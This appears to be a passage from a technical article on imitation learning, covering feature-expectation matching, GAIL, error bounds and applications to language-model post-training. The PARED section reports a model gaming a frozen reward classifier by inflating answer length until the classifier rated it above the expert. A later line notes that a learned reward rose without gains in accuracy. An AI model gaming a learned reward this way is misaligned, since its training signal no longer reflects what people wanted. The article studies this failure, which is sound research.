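|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, feature matching was already as good as the expert. On the four-legged Ant, both linear methods did much worse than random actions, which score −70. With 25 demonstrations, feature matching on Ant fell further, to −5,122. Noise in μE can't easily explain this, so the cause is more likely the features or the policy search.

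GAIL isn't always better. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, it averaged −67 with four demonstrations, compared with −11 for copying actions and −43 for acting at random. It also needs a lot of simulated experience. On Ant, it used 25 million simulated state–action pairs to imitate about 200 demonstrated ones.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Copying actions fails partly because a small mistake leads to states that the demonstrations don't cover, where more mistakes follow. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) proved bounds on how fast such errors can grow. The bounds depend on which moments the learner matches and in which states. A moment is the expected value of some function of behaviour, so feature expectations are moments.

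Let T be the number of steps in an episode, with rewards between −1 and 1. Let ε be the learner's remaining error per step on the function in the class where that error is largest, after rescaling the class to a standard size. H bounds how much a single wrong action can reduce the total reward if the expert takes over afterwards.

| What the learner matches | What it requires | Largest shortfall in value |
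|---|---|---|
| Rewards along its own trajectories | Practice in the environment | O(εT) |
| Action values in the expert's states | Recordings only | O(εT²) |
| Action values in its own states | Practice, and an expert who answers questions | O(εHT) |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum margin planning, maximum entropy IRL and GAIL all match rewards. Copying actions belongs in the second row, and DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in states the learner has reached, belongs in the third. Swamy and colleagues also give examples in which the first two bounds are tight up to a constant factor. For the third, their worst example has a shortfall of order εT.

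One of these examples is a walk along a cliff, where a wrong action at the first step leads to a fall and a loss of 1 at every remaining step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a learner judged only in the expert's states can fall with probability 0.1, because one wrong step in 100 at that probability adds only 0.001 to its average error. Its expected loss is about 10. A learner judged on its own trajectories incurs a loss at every step it spends at the bottom, so the same ε limits its probability of falling to about 0.001 and its expected loss to about 0.1.

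Abbeel and Ng's theory already had this linear growth, with 1/(1−γ) in place of T. An error of ε per step in the rescaled feature expectations leads to a total loss of at most ε/(1−γ). Swamy and colleagues show that this linear growth doesn't depend on the rewards being linear.

Matching rewards is a harder search than matching action values, however. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a learner with 4 actions and 20 steps has to choose among 4²⁰ (about a trillion) trajectories. To match action values, it chooses among only 4 actions at each of 20 given states. A small ε can also be hard to reach. In the cliff example, a learner that matches rewards must keep its chance of a wrong first step to about ε, whereas a learner that copies actions can have a chance of εT and still meet the same ε. The better bound therefore assumes a more accurate policy.

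### Why the classifier needs a memory

In a post on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with his own proposal to train an imitator against a classifier. He considers the correspondence "essentially perfect". The post describes the SVM as distinguishing the expert from every earlier policy. Including all the earlier policies matters because, if a classifier is trained only against the latest one, it and the learner can cycle through the same strategies.

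In the three-policy example, the expert splits time equally between B and C, and the learner currently always picks B. The weights that best separate the expert from the learner point in the direction (−1, 1), so the planner switches to always picking C. The best weights then point in the direction (1, −1), so the planner switches back to B, and the cycle repeats forever. Abbeel and Ng's search keeps both policies on its list, finds that no weights separate the expert from both, and stops with a mixture that matches the expert's feature expectations.

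Christiano describes the general problem as learning to play a zero-sum game, in which responding to the opponent's last move is a poor strategy. He recommends multiplicative weights, which he describes as training against all earlier strategies with equal weight and rewarding unpredictable play. Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this for finite problems in which the learner can represent every policy. In their version, one player must use a no-regret method, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, while the other may respond almost optimally to the current move.

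GAIL trains its classifier on learner samples from the current policy only. The classifier's weights retain some information about earlier policies because each update is small, but this doesn't guarantee convergence. *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy et al., 2021) proposes AdRIL, which stores all of the learner's past behaviour. It gives the expert's actions a reward of +1 and the learner's actions from past rounds a reward of −1/k, where k is the round number. AdRIL outperformed GAIL on every control task in the paper.

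Memory doesn't help if the learner can't copy the expert. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. Suppose the features are score and stars, the human's feature expectations are (0.8, 0.5), and the learner can reach any score up to 0.8 but no stars. The closest it can get is (0.8, 0), so the separating weights point in the direction (0, 1). A learner trained on those weights gets no reward for scoring points. Christiano suggests that the human look at what the classifier has learned and stop collecting stars. The learner can then match the demonstration, but this requires the expert to play differently.

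### Matching learned features without an adversary

If the rewards are linear, finding the best classifier takes one subtraction, so there is no need to train one. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, combine this shortcut with learned features. Their method trains three things together:

- A network that turns each state into a feature vector φ(s). The best version learned features that help predict the next state.
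- A second network that estimates successor features, μ(s,a), which are the feature expectations of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy.
- The policy, which it improves under the weights w = μE − μ(π). The value of an action is then w · μ(s,a).

These are the weights of Abbeel and Ng's projection method, and Ho and colleagues had already used them with policy gradients. The learned features and the way of estimating their expectations are new. With fixed features, small steps under these weights reduce one fixed distance, so the learner doesn't have to keep adapting to a changing classifier. In the example with B and C, it would settle at an even split.

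Jain and colleagues gave each method a single demonstration on ten simulated control tasks. Their method used only the states, not the expert's actions, so in principle it could learn from video. Its average score, scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the expert 1, was 16% higher than its competitors'. When they switched to a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, its score barely changed, while the adversarial methods did considerably worse.

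Instead of relying on the designer's judgement, the method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. Jain and colleagues cite the good results as evidence for this assumption, but the training does not ensure that it holds. Features that predict how a robot's body moves would probably capture running speed, but they may capture much less of what a person cares about.

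### Language models

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next piece of text. Developers usually learn its rewards from people's preferences between responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists reasons to use demonstrations instead, including the cost and noise of preference labels and the privacy risk of showing data to annotators.

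Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, apply feature-expectation matching almost unchanged. A frozen copy of the model supplies the features φ, taken from its internal activations at three depths. For each prompt, the model samples several continuations ŷ₁, ŷ₂, … and each one receives the reward

rⱼ = 2φ(ŷⱼ) · [φ(y) − average of φ over the other samples],

where y is the demonstrated continuation. The bracket estimates the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations, so these are again the projection method's weights. Because each prompt has its own difference, an excess on one prompt can't cancel a shortage on another, as it can in maximum margin planning.

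On programming and translation tasks, this method consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. It was competitive with reinforcement learning that used a program to check answers, although it had no such checker. Reinforcement learning with the checker left the model's features further from those of the demonstrations than before training. Jelassi and colleagues note that matching features implies matching the whole distribution of text only if the features are rich enough, and they hypothesise that theirs are nearly rich enough.

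At the other extreme, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses eight human-readable features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and length. Its method, PARED, trains a logistic classifier on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. The classifier can do no better than chance if and only if the averages of all 44 terms match between the two classes. PARED is thus a form of feature-expectation matching, and one can read the learned reward from the classifier's coefficients.

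They trained a three-billion-parameter model on 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and for children. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. The table shows the share of comparisons the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Then maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
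| Then PARED with a frozen classifier | 58.1% |
| Then PARED with a refitted classifier | 85.8% |

The frozen classifier failed because it had learned to treat length as a sign of expertise. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's answers above the expert's. A ranking SVM fitted once to a fixed list of policies makes the same kind of error. Refitting the classifier on both the initial data and a buffer of recent answers kept the average length near 648 tokens, as Christiano's argument would suggest. When length was not among the features, the frozen and refitted classifiers did about equally well.

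Feature matching may not explain the 85.8%. Wiliński and colleagues report that PARED moved the features closer to the demonstrations when it started from the original model, but further from them when it started from the fine-tuned one. With a different model, Gemma 3, simply maximising the two scores after fine-tuning won 75.9% of comparisons, while PARED won 61.8%.

Other researchers apply the adversarial approach to reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model and a critic against each other, and both reason before they answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine settings. This count somewhat favors the learned reward, because it uses the level of reward detail that worked best in each setting. The learned reward sometimes rose while accuracy on new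 questions did not.

### Which guarantees survive

The bound on the learner's loss still holds, because it never depended on linearity, but we can no longer check that the gap between the learner and the expert is small. With linear rewards, we can compute the gap from the feature expectations. A neural network classifier gives only a lower bound on it, because training may not find the best classifier. If the classifier does no better than chance, the learner may match the expert, or the classifier may be poor.

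The bounds on the number of rounds no longer hold either. Abbeel and Ng's bound and Syed and Schapire's both assume a planner that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward, but policy gradients guarantee only a local optimum. The proofs also rely on mixing policies. Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't average their behaviour, and the final network may not perform as well as the mixture of all earlier ones.

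Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations can still be calculated for learned features, but it is too loose to be useful. GAIL's classifier for Ant has about 22,000 weights. If we count every possible setting of these weights, at 32 bits each, as a separate feature, the number of features k is so large that ln k is about 490,000. For a rescaled tolerance of 0.1, the bound then requires about 98 million demonstrations, whereas GAIL did well with four. Its success must depend on regularities in the task or the training that the bound does not account for.

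Syed and Schapire's result that the learner may beat the expert on every feature fails here for a different reason. It requires knowing whether each feature's weight is positive or negative, but a flexible network can reward or penalise any behaviour, so the learner can only match the expert. GAIL's average score on Humanoid is higher than the expert's, but this doesn't contradict the point because the difference is smaller than the variation between the expert's runs.

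Using neural networks doesn't ensure that the reward is recovered either. When GAIL succeeds, the best classifier outputs ½ everywhere, so the reward is the same for every action and every policy is optimal under that reward. Abbeel and Ng's search has the same problem when its margin reaches zero.
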